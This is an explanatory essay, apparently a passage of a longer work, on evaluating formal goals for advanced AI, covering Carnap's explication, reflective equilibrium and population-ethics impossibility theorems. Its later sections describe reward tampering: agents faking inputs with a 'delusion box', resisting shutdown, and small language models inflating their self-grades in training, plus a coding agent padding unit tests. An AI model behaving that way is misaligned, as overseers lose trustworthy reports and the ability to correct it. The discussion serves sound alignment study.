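# How to Judge a Formal Goal for Advanced AI

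## What is a formal goal, and why are precision and computability not enough?

A formal goal is an objective stated mathematically. It gives each outcome, history or action a numerical score, and the system should prefer higher scores. Engineers and economists call this an objective function. Writers on artificial intelligence also use "utility function" and "reward function", which differ slightly in what they score. A route planner that scores each route by the fuel it saves has a formal goal, and so does a chess program that rates positions.

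The choice of objective matters more when a system is much more capable. A system that can outplan its designers may raise its score in ways they never thought of, and they may be unable to stop it once they notice. Some researchers have looked for an objective exact enough to write down in a few lines, such as maximizing reward, human empowerment, or progress in compressing data. Stating an objective this exactly is a real achievement, since most descriptions of what AI ought to do are vaguer. But it settles only what the system would aim at, not whether anyone should want the result.

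### What the score attaches to

A goal over observations scores only what reaches the system's inputs, such as camera images or a number that an operator types in. A goal over world states scores how things are, whether or not the system perceives them. For example, "a high thermometer reading" is a goal over observations and "a warm room" is a goal over world states. Heating the room can achieve both, but holding a match to the thermometer achieves only the high reading. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses goals over world states, with a function that gives every possible state of the world the value humans place on it.

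A goal can also score whole histories. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, assign a utility to each complete record of the agent's actions and the inputs it receives. Finally, a goal can score actions directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call such objectives deontological, and give the example of training a system to imitate what people did. They call objectives that depend only on outcomes consequentialist. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

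An agent rarely knows which outcome its behaviour will bring about, so the usual rule is to maximize an expectation. Take a policy, which is a plan for what to do in every situation. List the possible outcomes, multiply the score of each by its probability under that policy, and add up the products:

$$\text{expected score of } \pi \;=\; \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid \pi)\, r(o)$$

Here π is a policy, o is an outcome, ρ(o | π) is the probability of that outcome under the policy, and r(o) is the outcome's score. The agent follows the policy with the largest sum.

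Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the rule with a small example. At every step, an agent picks either action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward counts for half its value at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always picking action 1 has an expected total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, while always picking action 2 has an expected total of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3. An agent that maximizes the expected total therefore picks action 1. If action 2 gave a reward of 4, its total would be 4/3, and the agent would pick it instead. The agent's choice depends on the rewards it is given, and the rule can be applied to any rewards.

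### Precision and computability

A goal is precise if two competent readers, given the same description of what happened, compute the same score. "Promote human flourishing" is not precise, because two thoughtful people can look at the same society and disagree about how well it is doing. An example of a precise goal is the number of unit tests passed, where a unit test is a short automatic check on a piece of code.

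A goal is computable if a program can calculate the score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give the standard definition that a function is computable when a single program returns its value for every input. Wyeth and Hutter use a weaker version for functions that a program can only approximate from below. The program produces rising estimates that approach the right value, but an observer can't tell how far the current estimate is from it.

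Precision does not guarantee computability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that no program can exactly carry out AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, even though AIXI is completely defined. The length of the shortest program that prints a given text is also a definite number, but a classic theorem shows that no program can find it for every text.

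Even a well-defined score can leave an agent with no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter raise this difficulty for goals about the infinitely distant future. Suppose an agent scores 1 − 1/n for pressing a button on day n, and 0 for never pressing it. Whichever day it chooses, pressing a day later would score higher, so no policy is best.

A formal goal should be precise and computable partly because a training process needs a score that a machine can calculate repeatedly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a deeper reason in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argue that when mistakes could be catastrophic, good test results and intuition are not enough, and developers also need to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should be expected to solve it.

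Soares and Fallenstein draw a comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution, a search through the full tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can build that tree, but programmers can use the description to understand what their practical methods approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want something similar for general intelligence. The research group Orthogonal goes further and argues for fully mathematical goals.

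Critics can also work out the consequences of an exact goal and show where it goes wrong, which is much harder to do with a slogan.

### A paperclip count

The standard example of an exact but terrible goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence, a system that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, with this as its only goal. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the goal exact by multiplying the number of paperclips by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe.

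This goal passes both tests. Once someone specifies which shapes and sizes count as a paperclip, two readers given the same history will reach the same total. A program can keep a running count, and because the count never falls, it approximates the final score from below.

Suppose the world now holds a trillion paperclips (the exact number hardly matters) and so scores 10¹² points a second. The Earth contains about 2 × 10²⁴ kilograms of iron. If all of it were made into one-gram clips, there would be 2 × 10²⁷ of them, and the score would be two quadrillion times higher. People affect the score only by making clips or using up metal.

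Precision and computability do not limit how bad a goal's highest-scoring outcome can be, as the paperclip example illustrates. The paperclip count is already exact, so making it more precise would not help. Nobody proposes to build an AI with this goal, and the example is not an argument against any serious proposal.

Serious proposals start much closer to what people want. The true value of an outcome is how good it is by the standard the designers care about, whether or not anyone can write that standard down. A proxy is a formal goal that designers use in place of the true value because the two are similar. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund et al.) uses r\* for the true reward and r̂ for the proxy. The agent maximizes r̂, but r\* measures how good the result is for the designers. In one example, a coding agent's proxy counts the unit tests its software passes. The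 count usually rises as the software improves, but the agent can also raise it without improving the software, by writing ten thousand tests that check whether 1 equals 1.

A goal can sound humane and still differ widely from what its makers intended. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers a superintelligent system told to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. That wording would allow the system to steal resources, spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, and kidnap test subjects. The system would probably realize what its makers meant, but Soares argues that understanding their intent would not commit it to following it. Similarly, people know that natural selection tied sexual pleasure to reproduction, but they still use contraception.

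*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by Marklund and colleagues, assumes that a designer could in principle write down the true value, given enough time. This is a generous assumption, because it supposes that one exact function lies behind the vague idea of a good outcome. Until the designer has written that function down, they face what the paper calls specification uncertainty, which is doubt about which formula expresses the preferences they already have, rather than doubt about facts.

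### Carnap's four requirements

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a procedure he called explication, in which a theorist replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. In one of his examples, everyday speech starts with "warm" and moves to "warmer than", and science then replaces these with a temperature in degrees.

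Carnap set four requirements for the replacement. It must be similar enough to the old concept to be used in its place in the contexts that matter. It must be exact. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that people can use it to state many general laws. It should also be simple, although simplicity counts only after the other three. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* reports that Carnap sympathized with the philosopher Arne Naess's comparative idea of exactness, which is roughly that an expression gets more precise as the range of readings it admits narrows. All four requirements are matters of degree. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, adds that a replacement is adequate only if it meets each requirement to a sufficient degree, and that an inexact concept has no single correct replacement, only better and worse ones.

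Exactness is the easiest of the four criteria to meet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto and kept the other eight planets. A rule that counted every body in solar orbit with an even catalogue number as a planet would have been just as exact, but useless to astronomers. The paperclip count is a similarly poor replacement for "good outcome". It is exact and simple, and theorists have even drawn some general conclusions from it, but it has no similarity to the original idea.

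Similarity leaves room for revision. Biologists stopped classifying whales as fish because the new grouping served biology better, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* cites the case to show that even clear applications of the old concept may change. A defender of a formal goal can therefore reasonably argue that when the goal ranks an outcome strangely, the formula may be right and common opinion wrong.

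Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an ordinary concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject" instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear once the language is made precise. This reply is decent when the aim is to advance a theory, but weaker when a powerful system will act on the new concept. A biologist can misclassify whales without affecting them, but a system that maximizes the wrong account of flourishing changes the lives the word was meant to describe.

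If, as Carnap held, an inexact concept has no single correct replacement, then r\*, the unique true value function, is an idealization useful for proving theorems. Several formulas might serve equally well, so a test of a formal goal only has to show whether the goal falls clearly outside the acceptable range.

### Two questions, five tests, four proposals

A formal goal raises two questions. Would the results be good if a capable system pursued it, and can anyone build a system that does? Soares and Fallenstein treat these as separate challenges and add a third, making sure that the system helps its programmers correct their mistakes. The answers to the two questions can differ. Building a system that pursues the paperclip count would make things worse. A goal with excellent consequences is worth writing down even if no one knows how to build a system that pursues it, because someone may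 later find a way. The engineering problem is real, since according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a trained system does not satisfy even the learning objective that its developers stated.

Five tests go beyond precision and computability.

1. The goal should fit people's considered judgements, meaning the moral and practical judgements that survive reflection, information and comparison with their other judgements.
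2. Its score should depend on the state of the world and not only on the data that reach the system.
3. It should be robust to optimization, so that the outcomes a powerful search ranks highest are still good ones.
4. A system with this goal should accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible, a property that researchers call corrigibility.
5. Developers should be able to put the goal into a system that they train.

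There are four proposals to try them on.

- Compression progress, which Soares discusses in the version of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, counts the bits a learner saves when it improves its compressed description of the data it has already seen.
- Reward maximization means choosing actions to maximize the expected sum of a numerical signal that arrives over time.
- Empowerment measures how much an agent's choices can affect its future, classically as the channel capacity, in bits, from its actions to later states.
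- Goals that defer to human judgement score outcomes by what people would conclude about them, for instance after thinking for a very long time, as Bostrom suggested in 2003.

Carnap's requirements allow some trade-offs, so a gain in fruitfulness can make up for a loss of similarity. Several of the five tests are also matters of degree. A goal can fit considered judgements more or less closely, hold up under more or less optimization pressure (how strongly and how widely a system searches for high scores), and be easier or harder to train into a system. But for any system that its operators could not otherwise stop, failing the test of accepting correction rules a goal out, because it removes the chance to repair any other failure. Failing the test of reference to the world also rules a goal out once a system can take over the channel that supplies its data, because a high score then carries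 no information about the outside world. An extreme enough failure on a test of degree can rule a goal out too. If the highest-scoring outcome within the system's reach is one in which everybody is dead, for example, the goal's other merits cannot make up for it.

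## Does the goal fit our considered judgements about what is good?

To check a formal goal against people's moral judgements, a critic picks a situation, works out which available outcome scores highest, and asks whether that outcome is good. If it isn't, either the goal or the judgement has to change. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described it for logic in the 1950s. He said that people drop a rule of inference when it leads to a conclusion they cannot accept, and drop a conclusion when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in 1971.

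The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls counted only considered judgements, which come from someone who is reasonably well informed, is not scared or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose from the answer. In the narrow version of reflective equilibrium, the thinker looks for principles that match these initial judgements and makes minor adjustments for exceptions. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, the thinker also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories from fields such as psychology, and may revise any judgement. The wide version is fairer to a formal goal because the goal's defender can challenge the judgements too.

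### A worked case: total happiness

Suppose the goal is to maximize total happiness. A theorist makes it exact by scoring how happy each mind is at each moment and adding up the scores:

$$H = \sum_i \int h_i(t)\,dt$$

Here h_i(t) is the happiness of mind i at time t. This goal ranks outcomes sensibly in everyday situations. For example, curing a painful disease or feeding hungry people raises H. Problems arise when a system can decide which minds exist.

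A system with a limited supply of energy gets the highest H by running whichever kind of mind yields the most happiness per watt. Suppose a person uses 100 watts and averages 7 on a ten-point happiness scale, while the smallest program that meets the theorist's definition of a happy mind uses a thousandth of a watt and stays at 10 (the program's figures are invented). The energy that supports one person would run 100,000 of these programs, which together score a million instead of 7. The system would keep memories, friends and plans only if they added more happiness than the same energy would add elsewhere. The best world by this goal therefore has as many copies as possible of one tiny mind and no people.

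In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) reach the same result with a story about an unstoppable genie that will enforce one moral theory throughout the universe. If the theory is hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that only pleasure and the absence of pain matter, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasant experience forever.

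Most people recoil from this world, but they would also lose their lives in it, and Rawls's conditions exclude judgements by people with a stake in the answer. We can remove that stake by imagining the loops in a distant galaxy where nobody lives. Would they be the best possible use of it, better than any civilization of people who learn, argue and love one another? Someone could think that the loops have some value and still answer no. That answer is enough to cast doubt on the goal, because H ranks the loops above every alternative.

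Revising the goal to count only human pleasure doesn't help much. Muehlhauser and Helm cite neuroscientists who describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, and a system could alter people's brains so that they felt maximum pleasure while lying motionless on the ground. A system with the goal of satisfying people's desires could take a similar shortcut by rewiring people to want something easy, which is simpler than building a world that suits their conflicting desires. Minimizing suffering is an even worse goal, because a system could achieve it by painlessly killing everybody.

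In *Complexity of value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines these repairs as a long conversation. The AI first proposes a universe of tiny learning algorithms receiving high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a convincing simulation. When its makers object that relationships should be real, it asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer its makers give supplies something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

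We could instead keep the goal and give up the judgement. A committed hedonist can reply that people undervalue the tiny minds because repetition looks dull from outside, although the minds themselves are never bored. This position is coherent, but accepting it means giving up many judgements about knowledge, friendship and achievement for the sake of one principle, and much of that principle's appeal came from how well it fitted our judgements about ordinary pleasures and pains.

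### Is human value too complex for a short formula?

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks such repairs keep failing because human value is complex. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and honour. People often try to shorten such lists by explaining one item as a means to another, for example by saying that freedom matters only because it makes people happy. Yudkowsky tests these explanations by looking for a better means to the same end. A system that could only nudge society might well promote happiness by giving people more freedom, but a powerful one could set their brains to maximum happiness and leave them no freedom. If that outcome seems bad, people value freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

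He also gives an argument from information theory. Suppose that an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length but only about 256⁹⁹⁰ programs of 990 bytes or fewer, and each program prints at most one text. So at most about one text in 256¹⁰, or roughly one in 10²⁴, has a program even ten bytes shorter that prints it. (Yudkowsky gives a much weaker bound, one in 1,024.) Far fewer texts can be printed by a ten-byte program. Anyone who proposes a very short goal is therefore assuming that the specification of human values is one of these extremely rare texts.

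The counting argument holds for texts picked at random, but the texts that interest people are seldom random. Ordinary software compresses English prose to less than half its length, and a short program prints the first million digits of π. Physicists would have been wrong to conclude from this argument that the motions of the planets had no short description. The argument does put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the short goal. The evidence that human value in particular lacks a short description has to come from Frankena's list and the record of failed reductions, and it is decent but not conclusive.

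Muehlhauser and Helm look for stronger evidence in psychology. In one experiment, researchers asked men which of two photographed women they found more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most of the men didn't notice the switch and readily explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected. Other studies suggest that smells and feelings of cleanliness affect moral judgements. Neuroscientists also find more than one valuation system in the brain, including a habitual one that repeats whatever worked before and a deliberate one that pursues goals.

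People's values could be simple even though, as these findings show, people are poor at reporting what they want and the machinery behind their choices is complicated. A person adding two numbers uses a huge number of neurons and sometimes gets the sum wrong, but addition has a very short definition. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that reflection might simplify people's values by removing accidents of evolution and culture. The findings are better evidence that nobody can write down human values by introspection than that those values are complicated. That is a serious problem for a designer even if the values are simple.

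Even if values are complex, a short goal might point to them without listing them. A library shelf mark of a dozen characters can identify a whole novel, provided the library exists. Similarly, the goal "what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer" is short because the details of their values are stored in the people. The shortest program that prints human values from nothing could be very long, but the shortest one that extracts them from a world with humans in it is much shorter.

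Yudkowsky limits his complexity argument to solutions that are "simple and non-meta", meaning goals that name what is good directly instead of saying where to find it. He also rules out a short program that would find value by re-running evolution until something like humanity appears, because it would need absurd amounts of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. So the argument counts against goals such as maximizing pleasure or compression. It does not rule out goals that defer to people, although those still have to specify whose judgement counts and under what conditions.

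### What happens when one part is missing?

Yudkowsky thinks a goal that was 95 per cent right could produce none of the value, which would make complexity a more serious worry. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the wish not to repeat the same thing. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind cares about the feelings people enjoy but not about what the feelings refer to, so it feels that it has helped a friend without having done so. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

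Whether an omission does this much harm depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose a system has 10 units of resources to divide between pleasure, p, and novelty, n, but its goal includes only pleasure, so it puts all 10 into pleasure. If the true value is p × n, the best split gives 5 × 5 = 25 and the system achieves 0. If the true value is √p + √n, the best split gives about 4.5 and the system achieves about 3.2, roughly 70 per cent of the best.

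Yudkowsky's examples all follow the multiplying pattern. Consciousness is the most convincing, since many people think a world without any experience would be worth nothing, whatever else happened in it. Honour seems more like a component whose loss would leave the rest worth having. *Value is Fragile* claims only that there is more than one component whose omission alone would destroy all value, which requires only two or three multiplying components. The damage also depends on how hard the system maximizes, and theorems on misspecified goals bound it under various assumptions.

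### A collision between plausible principles

So far each goal has failed on a particular example, so a designer might hope to find one with no bad examples. In population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist, there are proofs that this hope is vain. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies them to AI. He starts from a theorem that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius published in 2000. Any complete ranking of populations has to accept at least one of six conclusions:

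- **Repugnant Conclusion:** for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better.
- **Sadistic Conclusion:** adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people who are almost as happy as those already there.
- **Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion:** a population can be better than an equal one of the same size despite having less total happiness, a lower average and more inequality.
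- **Anti-Dominance:** a population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier.
- **Anti-Addition:** adding a group of people can be bad when adding a larger and worse-off group would be better.
- **Extreme Priority:** no number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's fall from a life barely worth living to one slightly worse than that.

The full proof is long, but the philosopher Teruji Thomas gives short proofs of several related results in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. One of them needs only three conditions. Egalitarian Dominance requires that, if two populations are equally large and have no inequality, the happier one is better. Dominance Addition requires that making everyone happier and adding new people with lives worth living doesn't make an outcome worse. Inequality Aversion requires that, if a few people are very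 well off and enough others are badly off, it would be no worse for everyone to be equally well off at a level just above that of the badly off.

In one population, 1,000 people each have an excellent life, at welfare level 100. A life at level 0 is neutral, and lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

| Population | Total welfare | Why it is at least as good as the row above |
|---|---|---|
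| 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | (starting point) |
| 1,000 at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | 200,000 | Dominance Addition |
| 100,000 at 2 | 200,000 | Inequality Aversion |
| 100,000 at 3 | 300,000 | Egalitarian Dominance (strictly better) |

So a population of 100,000 people with lives barely worth living is better than one of 1,000 people with excellent lives, and the same steps work for a starting population of any size. Inequality Aversion doesn't specify how many badly off people it takes to justify the levelling. With 99,000, levelling leaves total welfare unchanged, but a reader who thinks the best-off deserve more protection can use a million instead and reach the same conclusion.

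Thomas also derives the Repugnant Conclusion from Egalitarian Dominance and a condition he calls Quantity, on which a large enough increase in population can make up for a very small drop in welfare. Ninety-eight small drops take welfare from level 100 to level 2. Even if the population had to double each time, it would end at about 3 × 10³² people, which is enormous but finite.

Familiar objectives break different conditions. Maximizing total welfare means accepting every row of the table, and therefore the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximizing the average means rejecting the second row, where the average falls from 100 to 2, but it has a worse problem. It makes adding ten people in agony at −100 to the original population better than adding 1,000 people at level 90, because the ten lower the average only to about 98, while the 1,000 lower it to 95.

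Any objective that gives every outcome a number puts all outcomes in a single order, so it must violate at least one of the conditions, however carefully the formula is written. Eckersley points out that learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid this, since a neural network that outputs a score still ranks every outcome, and its human supervisors' choices contain the same conflicts. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't avoid it either, because a rate that seems reasonable for today's population could leave the average with almost no influence once technology allows a far larger population.

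Few current systems choose between whole populations, but a system that allocates medical resources does trade length of life against quality of life and fertility. Eckersley expects similar results wherever objectives compete, as already happens with rival definitions of fairness. Cowen (1996), in *Learning from the Repugnant Conclusion*, also traces the population puzzles to a general difficulty in ranking outcomes by several values at once.

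Zuber and colleagues (2021) argue that a theory of population ethics does not have to meet one of these conditions, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Some of them think the conclusion is true, and others think it makes no sense. But a theory that accepts it still faces another impossibility result, which Arrhenius (2011) derives in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* by replacing the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker requirement. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and repaired it by proving a slightly weaker result. He considers the resulting conclusion not much less repugnant. Given a suitable background population, it ranks a very large number of barely good lives together with some terrible ones above a population of excellent lives.

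The philosopher Simon Knutsson disagrees that every theory is unsatisfactory, because he does not share all the judgements behind the conditions. Some of those judgements assume that one person's happiness can counterbalance another's misery. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the six conclusions into a high-stakes system while there is so little agreement about which to accept. That is a reasonable worry about deployment, but some objectives are still worse than others. Many careful people can live with the defect of implying the Repugnant Conclusion, but hardly anyone could live with an objective that recommends torture to protect average wellbeing.

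### Objectives that carry uncertainty

Eckersley concludes that a high-stakes system should not have a single ranking of outcomes. One alternative is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two comparisons have to stay open, because if the system accepts all three steps in the table, they already settle the comparison between the last row and the first. He proves that this requirement holds for every impossibility theorem with this circular structure.

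The other option is to give each comparison a probability, such as 70 per cent that A is better than B. The table's three steps and the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion make a circle of four comparisons, and every complete ranking contradicts at least one of them. The four probabilities of error must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. For a circle of n + 1 comparisons, the bound is 1/(n + 1). Almost nobody doubts Egalitarian Dominance, so the other three probabilities of error must add up to at least about 1, and one of them must be at least about a third.

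A system with such an objective still has to act, which Eckersley admits is the largest difficulty with partial orders. The system could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but he finds none of these ideal. Even doing nothing has consequences. Probabilities give the system more information, so it could take the action most likely to be best when that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

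The standard way to use these probabilities is to have the system maximize the expected score p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + ..., where p₁ is the probability it assigns to objective u₁, p₂ the probability it assigns to u₂, and so on. This sum gives one number for each outcome, so it is again a single objective and the impossibility theorems apply to it.

Comparing options in pairs avoids that result but creates another problem. Suppose four rankings each have a probability of 1/4 and each breaks a different link in the circle, so every link holds with probability 3/4. A system that swaps whenever the alternative is probably better would move from the first row of the table to the second, third and fourth, and then back to the first. If the system instead compares all four options together, they tie and it asks a human, who faces the same dilemma. That is probably the best outcome available, but it requires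 someone to be there to ask.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others, except those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and there is reason to doubt it. Money, computing power and security are useful for almost any objective, so a system with uncertain objectives still has a reason to acquire them.

### Testing by cases and testing by axioms

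The galaxy of happy loops tests a goal against a specific case, while the table tests it against axioms, which are general conditions that every acceptable goal should meet. Cases are concrete and need little mathematics, but each one covers only a situation that somebody thought of. A designer can patch the goal to handle the loops without learning anything about the next failure. A theorem covers every possible objective, including those nobody has proposed yet. Axioms can also help construct a goal, and the researchers Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham use them this way to derive their measure of human power.

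Axioms are no more certain than judgements about cases, though. Rawls allowed considered judgements at every level of generality, so an axiom is one too, and people usually test it by imagining cases. Its appeal can also depend on details of the model. Thomas notes that Quantity and Inequality Aversion seem plausible partly because he divides welfare into tiny steps, each worth about as much as eating a gram of chocolate. Someone who thinks that an excellent life differs in kind from a barely good one will deny that a series of such steps can lead from one to the other.

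The two tests work best together. A theorem shows which principles a designer cannot all accept, and cases help the designer decide which one to give up. A useful way to judge a particular formal goal is to find which condition it breaks and then look at the worst outcome that follows.

### How far can anyone trust these judgements?

Neither test is worth much if the judgements are unreliable. A study cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' answers, and that neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. Peter Singer's criticism is more general. People object more to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to diverting the trolley so that it kills someone else. Singer attributes this to emotions that evolved when all violence was at close range, and he sees no moral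 importance in the difference between the two ways of killing.

Defenders of the wide version answer that the method itself should take account of this evidence. Someone who learns that order affects their answers can consider the cases in several orders, and someone convinced by Singer can drop the footbridge judgement. Singer complains that a method able to absorb every criticism is "close to vacuous". The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that it still rules out exempting a favoured class of judgements from scrutiny or discarding another class in advance. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model of the process and uses computer simulations to show that adjusting commitments and theory to each other can improve the commitments, though simulations cannot show that people carry out the process well.

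People from different cultures may also start from different judgements and reach different conclusions, and even one person can reach more than one equilibrium. Scanlon advises finding the point where two lines of thought diverged and asking which side chose better. Sometimes both will have chosen well, and then two incompatible views are equally justified. This would be a serious problem for anyone seeking the one correct goal, but it matters less for rejecting bad goals, because people can reject the same outcome for different reasons. A Buddhist, a Kantian and a Catholic can all reject a galaxy of pleasure loops without settling their differences, although a strict hedonist will still disagree.

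Our judgements about extreme cases are harder to defend. Nobody has a trained sense of what 10³² lives amount to, and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI to have options that human concepts fit only awkwardly. He compares our position to that of ants trying to align humans with ants' interests. A defender of total happiness could fairly say that human judgement should carry little weight in such cases because it did not develop to deal with them. But support for the goal also comes from ordinary cases, so extending the formula to 10³² lives is as much of a guess as extending our judgement. When both are guesses and the outcome would be irreversible, it is sensible to avoid acting on either.

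## Does the goal refer to the world or only to the system's own data?

Total happiness is a bad goal because of the world it ranks highest. A goal can also fail because its score does not depend on the world at all. The first half of the test is whether the system could get full marks by changing its own inputs while the world stays as bad as before. The goal of a high thermometer reading fails, because holding a match to the thermometer is enough to raise the reading. The second half is whether the goal keeps its meaning when the system learns new things and its picture of the world changes.

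### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies the first half with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the observation the world returns and gives the agent the result. The initial program passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other. Taping a picture over a camera lens is a crude real-world version of this.

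They give the box to four idealized agents modelled on AIXI.

| Agent | What raises its score | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward number in its observations | Writes in the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success, the sooner the better | Writes in the shortest run of observations that counts |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Writes in a sequence that is easy to predict |
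| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many possible environments | Mostly leaves it alone |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box works. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent expects an average of r̄ without the box and assigns probability p to the box being real. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which assumes the agent would get full reward if the box weren't real. The box is the better choice once p is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). That threshold is two thirds for an agent that expects 0.5 without the box, and about 91 per cent for one that expects 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume the agent can become that confident by exploring.

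The threshold can be far lower for the goal-seeking agent, whose score halves with each step of delay. If the real task takes ten steps and a faked success takes three, the box is the better choice once p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it would make many wrong predictions about the complicated real world but hardly any about a sequence it wrote itself. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it learns nothing about the world from observations it made up.

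The reward-seeking agent overwrites only the reward and can still see everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves. This difference matters if something in the world can damage the agent. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box supplies full reward as long as the agent stays intact. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that such an agent would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

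One test is too little evidence for Ring and Orseau's conclusion that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent seeks knowledge of the world rather than anything people value, so it could learn a great deal in a world that is terrible for everyone else. Its score rises whenever it receives an input it thought improbable, and a screen of random static supplies those endlessly. Experimenters saw a similar problem when a curiosity-driven agent learned its task much more slowly after they gave it a television with channels to change. A system that seeks compression progress could likewise raise its score by feeding itself an encrypted stream and then revealing the key.

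### Tampering in trained systems

The four agents are mathematical ideals that no computer can run, but researchers have produced similar behaviour in small trained systems. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two language models on three tasks. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

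On one-sentence news summaries, the self-rewarding Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality was about 0.05. A model with outside rewards reached a quality of about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they were used as the reward and by about 0.55 when they weren't, so part of the gap was ordinary overconfidence. The second model, Mistral, also inflated its grades in arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75. The experiment gave the models an unusually easy way to cheat, and both were small by current standards. But it shows that ordinary training can lead a model to inflate its own grades without sophisticated planning by the model.

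One remedy is to cap how much a system can gain by tampering. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in simple grid worlds where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent also has three "needs" that build up over time, and it earns reward by relieving them. Each need starts at 0.5, and the total drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75. The total relief in an episode equals the starting drive minus the final drive, so it cannot exceed 0.75. Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero.

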